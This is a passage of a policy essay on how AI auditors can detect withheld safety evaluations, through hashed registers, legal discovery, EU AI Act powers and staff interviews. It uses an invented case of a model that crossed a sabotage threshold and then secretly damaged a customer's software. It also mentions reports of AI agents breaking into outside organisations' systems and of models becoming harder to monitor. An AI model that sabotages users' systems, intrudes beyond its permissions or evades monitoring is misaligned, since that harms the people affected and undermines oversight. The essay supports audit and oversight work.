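The auditor can use these entries to ask what was misconfigured about a test that ran to the end, and why the head of product let the company skip a repeat, even though none of them reveals that the model crossed the danger threshold. It can also see that the team's messages from 12 March will disappear on 10 June, so it should ask for those first. If the tag is a standard code, the auditor can search for it and find the other 17 runs.

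The developer could also add a column that shows which items it has given to the auditor.

### Evaluation registers and the EU Code of Practice

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A register of evaluations modelled on the FDA's could help auditors detect both. They could find missing reports by checking the list of planned tests, and softened findings by checking the thresholds the developer recorded in advance. A regulator or auditor could keep the register confidential, which would suit tests that are dangerous even to describe publicly. The register would work best for tests that developers plan and repeat for every major model. Engineers won't register tests they try on a whim, so software should add those runs to the register when they start.

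The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, already involves some of this work. Signatories agree to keep descriptions of their model evaluations and safety measures, which the EU's AI Office can request. A description of the evaluations behind a safety case may still leave out failed runs, abandoned tests and experiments that staff ran for other reasons. Gomez and colleagues point to commitment 8 of the code, which requires a company to make its board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how it manages systemic risks. Such a board would have good reason to commission a full index, though it could settle for summaries.

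### Fixing entries in time

An index made in advance is of little use if the developer can secretly rewrite it, but cryptographic hashes make changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, usually written as 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

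Each evening, the developer could hash its index and send the hash to the auditor, who would learn nothing about the contents. Months later, the developer would hand over the index, and the auditor would hash it and check that the two hashes match. If each day's index also included the previous day's hash, the developer couldn't alter an old entry without changing every later hash, and the auditor would already have those hashes.

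The developer can hash a single entry in the same way, but short entries need extra protection. If the hidden text can only be "threshold crossed" or "threshold not crossed", the auditor could hash both phrases and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveals the number later.

A matching hash proves that the file existed in exactly this form by the time the auditor received the string. This is useful for a plan registered before testing, because the developer has to decide what to list before it knows the results. Suppose 18 of its 400 planned evaluations will go badly, and it leaves 18 off the list without knowing which ones those are. Each bad evaluation has an 18/400 chance of being left off, so on average the developer would hide only 18 × 18/400, or about 0.8, of them. It would hide more if it could guess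 which tests the model was likely to fail.

Like a log protected against changes, a hashed index can be incomplete or contain false entries even if no one has altered it. A developer could run a test privately and register it only if the result was good. The auditor could catch this by comparing the registration time with the job's start time in the scheduler log. If the developer deletes a transcript, the auditor can't recover it from its hash.

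Hashes can also show that two models are the same. Gomez and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic check to confirm that the version a company tested for safety is the one it released. An auditor could use this check to catch a developer that evaluated version 3 and released version 3.1 under the same name.

### Cost, sensitive titles and unlisted channels

Writing an index can take a lot of work. Berman quotes a legal think tank, the Sedona Conference, which in 2016 called privilege logging "arguably the most burdensome and time consuming task" in producing documents. Much of that effort goes into lawyers' judgements about each document. A developer could generate most entries for training runs and evaluations automatically, since its systems already record dates, model versions and job numbers. A person would have to write up incidents and safety exceptions, but a well-run company should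 be doing that anyway. The judges in Vaughn's case accepted that the index they required might be a substantial burden, and hoped it would push agencies to disclose more and keep better files.

Titles can also reveal secrets. An entry for a test of a particular method for making a pathogen might help someone who wants to make it, and an entry for a huge training run could alert a competitor. Courts face this problem with intelligence records, where even the dates and lengths of documents may be useful to an adversary. According to the Department of Justice, judges often let agencies submit sensitive descriptions privately, but expect them to explain as much in public as they safely can. A developer could use neutral codes in the main index and let a few of the auditor's staff read the full titles on its premises.

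An agency may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. A developer might want to do the same for an unannounced model. An auditor that accepts this can't claim to have a complete index, and should state in its report that the developer withheld some entries.

The hardest objection to answer is that staff may change their behaviour. Berman notes that litigants have used privilege logs as evidence against the people who wrote them, so a developer's lawyers may advise engineers to choose bland titles. Staff might also move discussions to a private chat that isn't on the data map. An auditor can object to vague titles and pick some of the blandest entries to inspect. It can also check the documents it receives for references to missing material. If an engineer writes "see the other thread" and the index lists no other thread, the auditor should ask where it is.

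## Rights to demand evidence

An auditor with an index knows what to ask for, but a developer in a voluntary audit can still refuse. A discovery right attaches serious consequences to refusal. Its value depends on who may ask, what they may ask for, how precisely they must describe it, who settles disputes and what the consequences of refusal are. A weakness in one of these can undermine the rest. For example, a regulator that can impose enormous fines will still miss a document if it must request it by name and doesn't know it exists.

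The right to demand evidence is most developed in civil discovery, the stage before trial when each side of an American lawsuit can demand evidence from the other.

### Civil discovery, step by step

Suppose a logistics company sues the developer in the invented case because version 3 of the developer's model secretly damaged the company's software. The company wants to show that the developer had reason to expect this. The best evidence would be E-217, the sabotage test of 12 March in which the model crossed the danger threshold. But the company does not know about E-217 or the other 17 evaluations that the developer tagged "misconfigured" and set aside.

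The earliest duty is to preserve evidence. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant material, even if their normal policy is to delete it. The evaluations team's messages from 12 March are due to be deleted on 10 June. The developer must save them if the company's lawyer threatens to sue in May, but if the threat comes in July, the messages will already be gone and the developer will probably have broken no rule.

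The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in US federal courts, then require each side to make initial disclosures without waiting for a request. Each side has to identify only the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. The developer can list its 382 better evaluations and leave out E-217, so at this stage the company has little more than curated disclosure.

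The company can then request documents. It has to describe them with "reasonable particularity", but can describe a category instead of naming each item. A request for "all records of tests, finished or not, of whether version 3 would damage a user's systems" covers E-217 even though the lawyer who wrote it doesn't know E-217 exists. A request for everything about safety would probably be too vague. The developer normally has 30 days to respond. If it objects to part of a request, it must state whether it is withholding anything as a result. It must also list privileged documents in a privilege log.

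The evidence must also be proportional to the needs of the case. If the two sides disagree, a judge weighs the importance of the dispute, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination case in which an employee wanted emails from backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate what the tapes contained, then allowed the restoration but made the employee pay part of the cost.

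The company can also question a representative of the developer under oath. The company lists the topics in advance, and the developer must choose someone and prepare them to give the information reasonably available to the organisation. The representative can't just reply that another team handles the database. This is probably the most useful step for a party that doesn't know what evidence exists, because the company can ask which systems hold test results, what the status codes mean and when each system deletes its records. Judges are often less willing to allow questions about how the developer searched for evidence, unless there is some sign that the search went wrong.

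A lawyer must sign the developer's responses. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the response follows the rules. A judge can punish a lawyer who signs without good reason. The signature doesn't guarantee that the search found everything. If the developer's staff searched sensibly but overlooked E-217, the signature may still be proper.

### What happens when evidence disappears

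A party that disobeys an order to produce evidence risks paying the other side's costs, losing the right to argue certain points, or losing the case. Separate rules cover evidence that a party failed to preserve. The best-known penalty is an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury may assume the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party. In a later ruling in the Zubulake case, the judge allowed this inference because UBS employees had deleted emails after lawyers told them not to.

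Since 2015, the federal rule on electronic records has reserved this penalty for a party that meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. If the developer lost the chat messages through carelessness, a judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The rule does not apply if the same messages are available elsewhere.

An adverse inference lets a jury treat missing evidence as unfavourable, much as Grossman's apple buyers treated an unlabelled box as empty. But the jury can do this only if it knows that the evidence existed. The logistics company can't ask for a penalty over E-217 if it never finds out that the test took place. Index entries that survive deletion would help it find out, as would the scheduler's job numbers.

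### Getting unstuck

The company's first request may fail even if the developer answers in good faith. The engineers may call their sabotage tests the "integrity suite" while the lawyers search only for "sabotage". Or the developer may think that misconfigured tests don't count as tests. The company receives 382 records and has no particular reason to complain.

The auditor can do better by starting with things that any developer must have, such as an organisation chart, a list of databases, deletion schedules and an explanation of status codes. It can then use the terms in each answer to write the next request. Here, it learns from the first answers that "misconfigured" is a status code and that the head of evaluations assigns it. It requests every version 3 run with that code and receives 18 records. It then requests the transcripts of those runs and the team's messages from the same dates.

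At 30 days a round, this takes at least three months, and longer if the developer objects. An auditor with ten business days, as METR had for Mythos 5.1, would need answers within a day or two to get through the same number of rounds. The federal rules also limit each side to 25 written questions and ten depositions, in which witnesses answer under oath, unless the other side or the judge agrees to more.

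Cen and colleagues reviewed lawsuits about AI and other automated systems and found a recurring "Catch-22". A judge won't order disclosure until the person asking for it has shown why they need the evidence, but they can't show this without evidence that only the other side holds. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof".

Courts have disagreed about whether defendants can see the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA. In 2015, a California appeals court refused a defendant access, partly because the defence already understood the method from published articles. But published articles don't describe every choice the programmers made. In 2021, a New Jersey court granted access after the defence pointed to FST, a program that used a similar method. An audit of FST's code had found that the program left out some genetic data, which could overstate the likelihood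 of guilt and wasn't mentioned in its documentation. The defence knew this only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of FST's code.

Courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 21 of the 24 disputes that Cen and colleagues found. Those disputes involved one program and mostly one kind of case, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI developer would win. The New Jersey case is more instructive because it shows that findings about one system can justify a demand to inspect another. AI auditors could use the same argument if their contracts let them reveal what they found elsewhere.

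### Seven advantages that developers have

Cen and colleagues trace the problem to seven kinds of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who challenge them.

| Source of asymmetry | Why it matters to the person asking |
|---|---|
| Model | Without access, they can't test the system, and building a copy is very expensive |
| Data | Training and feedback data are costly to gather, and companies treat them as secret or private |
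| Documentation | It explains design decisions that outsiders can hardly infer |
| Logs | They show how the system behaves in real use, if the company has kept them |
| Expertise | Without it, people struggle to write precise requests or rebut technical claims |
| Compute | Large tests need a lot of computing power |
| Infrastructure | The company's internal tools make analysis much easier |

Without documentation and expertise, people also don't know what evidence exists, although the list doesn't include this as a separate item. A lawyer who has never worked with a training run may not know that it produces checkpoints, and so won't ask for them.

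Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, if a developer won't release the transcript of a test about weapons, it could let an auditor rerun the test on the same version of the model and provide the computing power to do so. This helps more with keeping material confidential than with making sure the auditor has all the evidence, since the auditor still has to know which test to rerun.

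They propose a test that judges could use when the two sides can't agree:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the person asking can already prove their claim, or couldn't prove it even with the company's level of access.
2. The judge compares the benefit and risk of the request with those of a baseline, which is the least access that would let the person reproduce the basis of their claim. The request passes if its benefit divided by its risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
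3. The company may offer a substitute that does the same job without lowering that ratio. It may even accept an adverse inference in order to keep a secret.

Benefit here means roughly what the person would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and risk includes the size and likelihood of a possible loss. Suppose a judge gives the baseline a benefit of 10 and a risk of 5, for a ratio of 2. A list of all 400 evaluations might have a benefit of 6 and a risk of 1, so it passes with a ratio of 6. A copy of the developer's whole archive, with a benefit of 30 and a risk of 20, fails with a ratio of 1.5.

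These numbers are invented, and a judge's would often be guesses too. A bigger difficulty is that the judge must first work out what the company has, which the person asking may not know and the company may not volunteer. The judge would probably need to start by ordering an index of it. An auditor using the test would also need a different baseline, because an auditor isn't suing anyone. That baseline could be the least access needed to recheck a safety claim that the developer has published.

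### OpenAI's chat logs

The best-documented attempt to get internal data from an AI developer was made in the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. They wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

The dispute was first about whether OpenAI had to preserve the logs. Law360 reports that Judge Sidney Stein told the company in June 2025 to keep preserving them, despite its concerns about users' privacy. The order covered conversations that users had deleted.

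The parties then argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business and education customers and outside software using OpenAI's models. According to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, noted that 20 million is a small part of the "tens of billions" of logs that OpenAI stores.

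OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claims, and that the publishers conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, under a protective order that limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. He found that Wang hadn't ignored less burdensome options, according to *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (Mealey's, 2026). Currier quotes a Bloomberg Law report as saying that no case law requires a court to choose the least burdensome option.

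The order gives the publishers more complete evidence than OpenAI's offer would have. If OpenAI had run the search, it would have decided what counted as a match, and the publishers could not have checked the conversations it rejected. With the whole sample, they can run their own searches and change them as they learn more. They still can't draw conclusions about business customers, whose conversations were not in the sample.

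In March 2026, Wang added 88 million logs that predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text, along with parts of a journal kept by the company's president, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Few outsiders would think to request a private journal, but extracts from this one had already come out in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against OpenAI.

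A search can go wrong even when a company gives access, as happened in the same lawsuit. According to Cen and colleagues, OpenAI set up two virtual machines, computers that exist only in software, on which the publishers' lawyers could search its training data for their articles. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results stored on one machine disappeared. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the publishers had used the machine.

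The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny individual facts about the data, which by OpenAI's account amounted to nearly 500 million requests. The two sides eventually moved towards having OpenAI search for web addresses and six-word sequences that the publishers supply. This search is precise enough to be manageable, but it could miss an article that someone paraphrased or that another site republished with small changes.

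### The European Commission's powers

A private auditor can't use civil discovery unless it sues someone. Some regulators can demand evidence without suing, and the strongest such powers that now apply specifically to AI developers are in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could use them from 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers to write, as well as any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. A request must specify the information and set a deadline. The developer is responsible for an incomplete answer even if its lawyers supplied it.

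If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

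The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later specified what that access may involve. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for their tests. But the access concerns a particular model, so an evaluation of the flagship wouldn't reveal a second model that nobody had mentioned. Neither article gives the Commission a right to enter a developer's offices or browse its internal messages.

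The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine negligent as well as deliberate failures, so in this respect its power is stronger than an American judge's power to order an adverse inference over lost files.

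The wording of a request can affect how much a developer discloses. If the Commission asked the invented developer for "documentation of your evaluations", the developer could send 382 records and argue that misconfigured runs don't count. Asking how many evaluations it had started, including any it abandoned or excluded, would remove that excuse. But the Commission would still have to discover that an answer was false before it could fine the developer.

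### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30.

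OpenAI and Anthropic have received further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, report that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that it judged them insufficient. Voluntary disclosure is a good starting point when the regulator can then demand more evidence.

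In November, the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents is useful when a regulator doesn't know what exists, because the question covers incidents that never made the news.

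It isn't clear how far these powers reach. The Act exempts some research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, a developer could refuse to answer questions about a model it uses only internally, however dangerous tests show the model to be. The exemption is probably a weaker excuse once the model is on the market, because the developer then has a duty to assess the model's risks.

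Staffing also limits enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, little more than one for each company that received a request. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who argue that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the Commission may rarely notice an incomplete answer, even though it can punish one.

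### California, New York and Congress

American states have so far mainly required developers to report information themselves. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

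These duties cover some things that an official wouldn't know to ask about, including internal models. But the act doesn't create a general right to demand the tests that a summary is based on. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older laws, though only if someone already suspects a violation.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have made developers keep detailed records of their safety tests and show officials a fuller version of their safety protocol on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Hochul's announcement, the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3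 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a more direct discovery right by requiring developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

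### What a private auditor can demand

Most AI auditors have none of these powers. They can ask for whatever their contract covers, and the developer decides how to respond.

| | US civil lawsuit | European Commission | Voluntary audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The parties to the case | The Commission, through its AI Office | An auditor that the developer has accepted |
| For what | Relevant evidence that isn't privileged, in proportion to the case | Information needed to check compliance; access to models | Whatever the contract covers |
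| How precisely | By item or category | The request must specify the information | As the two sides agree |
| Who settles disputes | A judge | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | Usually the two sides themselves |
| What refusal costs | From legal costs to losing the case | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually a sentence in the auditor's report |

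Even that sentence isn't certain to appear, because some of METR's agreements let a company withdraw unannounced, or redact or veto the text.

An auditor's contract with a developer could include some features of a discovery right. The developer could agree to suspend deletion on the day it signs, answer requests within three working days, and send disputes to a neutral expert who may read the material in private. The contract could also require the auditor to publish the number of requests the developer refused, with a description of each, and bar the developer from redacting this list. These terms wouldn't have the force of a court order, but a developer that broke them would be in breach of contract.

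Private auditors may also be able to use the Commission's powers if it appoints them as independent experts. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it may count against the auditors who know the developers best.

### The fear of fishing expeditions

Lawyers call a request a fishing expedition when the person making it has no particular evidence in mind and hopes that something useful will turn up. Companies object that such requests are expensive, expose trade secrets and private conversations, and pressure them to settle weak claims to avoid the cost. An AI developer might add that answering auditors could take engineers away from fixing safety problems for weeks.

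A right to demand evidence can force a developer to hand over far more than is relevant. OpenAI had to produce 20 million conversations, of which, by its own count, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. A rival could also bring a claim mainly to learn how a developer trains its models.

An auditor can hardly avoid making speculative requests for evidence, because its job is to find problems that nobody has told it about. If it had to identify the evidence before asking for it, it could only confirm what it already suspected. It makes more sense to control how an auditor searches than to require it to know the result in advance.

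Proportionality is one limit on demands for evidence. In the Zubulake case, the court had a sample of backup tapes restored before it allowed the full restoration. An auditor could similarly ask for a few of the developer's excluded evaluations before demanding all of them. Sampling works well for problems that occur often, but a small sample will probably miss a single bad evaluation, so finding nothing in the first sample shouldn't always end the search.

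A neutral referee who understands the technology can deal with secrecy. Wang could protect ChatGPT users by removing their names and restricting who saw the logs, without letting OpenAI choose the logs. The Commission is less neutral, because it makes the request, judges the answer and proposes the fine. Its regulation gives a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the EU's courts can review a fine, but neither helps much when a developer just thinks a question is too broad.

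Auditors should probably request evidence in stages. An auditor can start with an index of documents, ask for short descriptions of whatever looks odd, and read full transcripts only where the descriptions leave a doubt. The developer then reveals little at the beginning, and the auditor doesn't have to read every document. But a developer that wants to delay can contest every stage, so each stage needs a deadline. The developer must also preserve everything from the start, including material the auditor hasn't yet asked for.

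## Interviews and protected reports from staff

Even a broad request for documents produces only what somebody recorded. In the invented case, the transcript of E-217 would show that the model crossed the danger threshold, but perhaps not why the head of evaluations called a finished test "misconfigured". The engineer who ran the test could probably explain that in five minutes. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews among the kinds of access auditors need.

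### What an interview can find

Some important facts exist mainly in people's memories. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after launching on a very cold morning. About two weeks later, a presidential commission was questioning NASA managers in a closed hearing when Allan McDonald, who worked for the company that made the booster rockets, spoke up from the back of the room. He said his company had recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Once the commission knew this, it could ask about the charts the company had faxed to NASA the night before the launch.

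Staff also know the developer's internal names for things. An engineer will call the sabotage tests the "integrity suite" without thinking, and may mention a chat channel or a spreadsheet that a colleague keeps on a laptop.

Interviews can also reveal gaps between policy and practice. Suppose the developer's written policy requires staff to repeat any misconfigured test before a release. An engineer may tell the auditor that the last time a test was misconfigured, the team ran out of time and the head of product let them skip the repeat.

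### Choosing people and questions

The auditor should choose interviewees from the organisation chart, not from a list the company offers. Under US audit standards, financial auditors should also question people outside management, including employees with different levels of authority. An AI auditor might pick some junior engineers who run the tests, someone who maintains the job scheduler, and a few people who have recently left the team. A single interview, like the one in METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, can't reveal that colleagues disagree.

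Open questions work better than closed ones when the auditor doesn't know what exists. Staff can simply answer yes to "Did you test for sabotage?", but "What else did you run that isn't in this list?" is harder to answer without thinking about the missing runs. The auditor should ask several people the same questions separately, preferably on the same day so they have less chance to compare answers. If one engineer says the team ran 382 evaluations and another says about 400, the auditor should investigate the difference, even if neither is lying.

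Each answer should then lead to a record, as in these examples from the invented case:

| Question | Possible answer | What to request next |
|---|---|---|
| Which result surprised you most? | One from the integrity suite in March | The transcript of E-217 |
| What do you do with a run that goes wrong? | Tag it "misconfigured" and leave it out of the summary | Every run with that tag |
| Where do you discuss results before anyone writes them up? | In the team's chat | The messages in C-31, before the system deletes them |
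| When did you last make an exception to the release policy? | In March, when we skipped a repeat | Exception X-9 and the reason for it |
| Who might disagree with you about this? | Someone who changed teams in April | An interview with that person |

### Why an answer is not enough

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can't conclude that a control works, or reduce the risk of a wrong audit opinion to an acceptable level, just by asking the company's staff. Under the international standard on audit evidence, inquiry alone ordinarily can't establish the absence of a material misstatement.

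Interviews are more useful for finding undisclosed tests than for showing that there were none. If an engineer remembers a sabotage test on 12 March, the auditor can look for it in the scheduler log. If ten engineers say that there were no tests beyond those the developer disclosed, the auditor still has to search the log, because the engineers may have forgotten a test or never heard of it. Their answers are still some evidence, especially if they had no chance to agree on a story.

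Staff may describe events that nobody recorded. For example, an engineer might say that two managers agreed in a corridor to drop a planned test. The auditor can interview the managers separately to see whether their accounts match, and check whether the test disappeared from the schedule at about that time. If it finds no other evidence, it should report the conversation as something staff described, not as an established fact.

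### Interviews under difficult conditions

A company may want its lawyer in the room during interviews. The lawyer represents the company, so the employee has to assume that management will hear every answer. The company may legitimately worry that an employee will reveal privileged legal advice, but its lawyer could explain beforehand which topics to avoid and then wait outside. If the company insists that the lawyer attend, the auditor should say so in its report and give less weight to an employee's statement that nothing is wrong.

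Staff can prepare for interviews without being dishonest, and civil discovery requires a company's representative to prepare. But if four engineers describe E-217 in the same unusual phrase, their accounts probably come from a single source. The auditor can ask for details that nobody would think to rehearse, such as who noticed the problem first and what they did that afternoon. It can also ask an engineer to open the evaluation dashboard and explain last week's runs, which is harder to script.

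People who fear for their jobs may say nothing. An auditor can make a source harder to identify by interviewing a whole team and leaving names out of its notes to the company. Its later requests can still expose the source. If only three people know about run E-217 and the auditor requests it the morning after speaking to one of them, management can easily guess who mentioned it. The auditor could instead request every run tagged "misconfigured", which would include E-217 without singling it out.

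Honest ignorance is a different problem, because many developers divide sensitive work among small teams. Suppose 40 people worked on version 3 and six of them know about the 18 missing evaluations. If the auditor interviews ten of the 40 at random, the chance that it misses all six is:

(34/40) × (33/39) × … × (25/31) ≈ 0.15

The auditor therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of interviewing at least one person who knows about the evaluations. If each of the six people who know is only 50 per cent likely to mention them, the auditor's chance of hearing about them falls to about 56 per cent. If only two people know and both would talk, the chance is 44 per cent. A developer that chose the ten interviewees could reduce all these chances to zero. Asking each interviewee who else to speak to should raise the chances, since people often know which team has the answer even when they don't have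 it themselves.

Confidentiality agreements can silence former staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Willison, wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested shares, which Piper thought were likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI abandoned these terms after they became public, but ordinary confidentiality clauses remain common. Before an audit starts, the developer should give current and former staff written permission to speak to the auditor, in a document they can keep and show to a lawyer.

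### How fraud comes to light

Research on corporate fraud suggests that insiders find much of what auditors miss. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases of people defrauding their own employers, as described by members who investigated them. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, and just over half of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed 3 per cent, although more than four in five of the organisations had their accounts audited.

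In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, no single group exposed most of the frauds. Employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name was known, that person lost their job, left under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties as a result.

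Both samples contain only detected frauds, so they can't show what share of all frauds tips or audits catch. Suppose examiners learn of 100 frauds, 43 of them through tips. The survey would report 43 per cent whether there were 200 frauds in total or 1,000, but tips would have caught 21.5 per cent of all frauds in the first case and 4.3 per cent in the second.

The samples may also understate what auditors contribute. An audit can deter a fraud, which then never appears in the figures, and an auditor's awkward question may prompt an employee to make the report that gets the credit. Fraud examiners may see many cases that began with tips because companies call them in when somebody complains. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, while the median loss in the 2024 survey was only $145,000.

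It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI. Victims of theft often notice that money is missing, and about a fifth of the tips in the survey came from customers. Nobody outside the developer would notice that an evaluation had been withheld. Employees are therefore a more important source, but an engineer who believes that the test really was misconfigured would see no reason to report that its results were withheld.

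### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council.

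OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say which information the researchers had shared or how.

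Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

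The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Someone whose job includes talking to an auditor can still share more than the company allowed, and a company can use a confidentiality policy to punish an employee for being too candid. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing the rule it says the researchers broke and a general description of what they shared.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Bot Mutiny quotes their letter, which says that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test the claim. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with an auditor, but not exactly what they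 did wrong, will probably avoid saying anything that might break a rule. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral in the dispute.

### OpenAI's rules for talking to assessors

Six weeks after the dismissals became public, OpenAI started a programme that let outside assessors work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors, and includes a protocol on "employee discussions and attestation".

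Apollo says its team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

A second rule limits what Apollo can publish from its discussions with OpenAI employees. Apollo says it can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

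Suppose an engineer at the invented developer tells an assessor about E-217 under these rules. If the assessor finds the test in a log, it can report it without an attestation, subject to any redactions. If it cannot access the log, it has to ask the developer, which can confirm the test or decline. A refusal would at least give readers a hint that something is missing, though they might not learn what.

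The attestation rule is partly sound, since auditors shouldn't rely on an employee's word alone. But financial auditors look for corroboration wherever they can, while an AI auditor may be able to get it only from the company. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. With access, an assessor could have checked many of the employees' answers against those messages without asking for an attestation.

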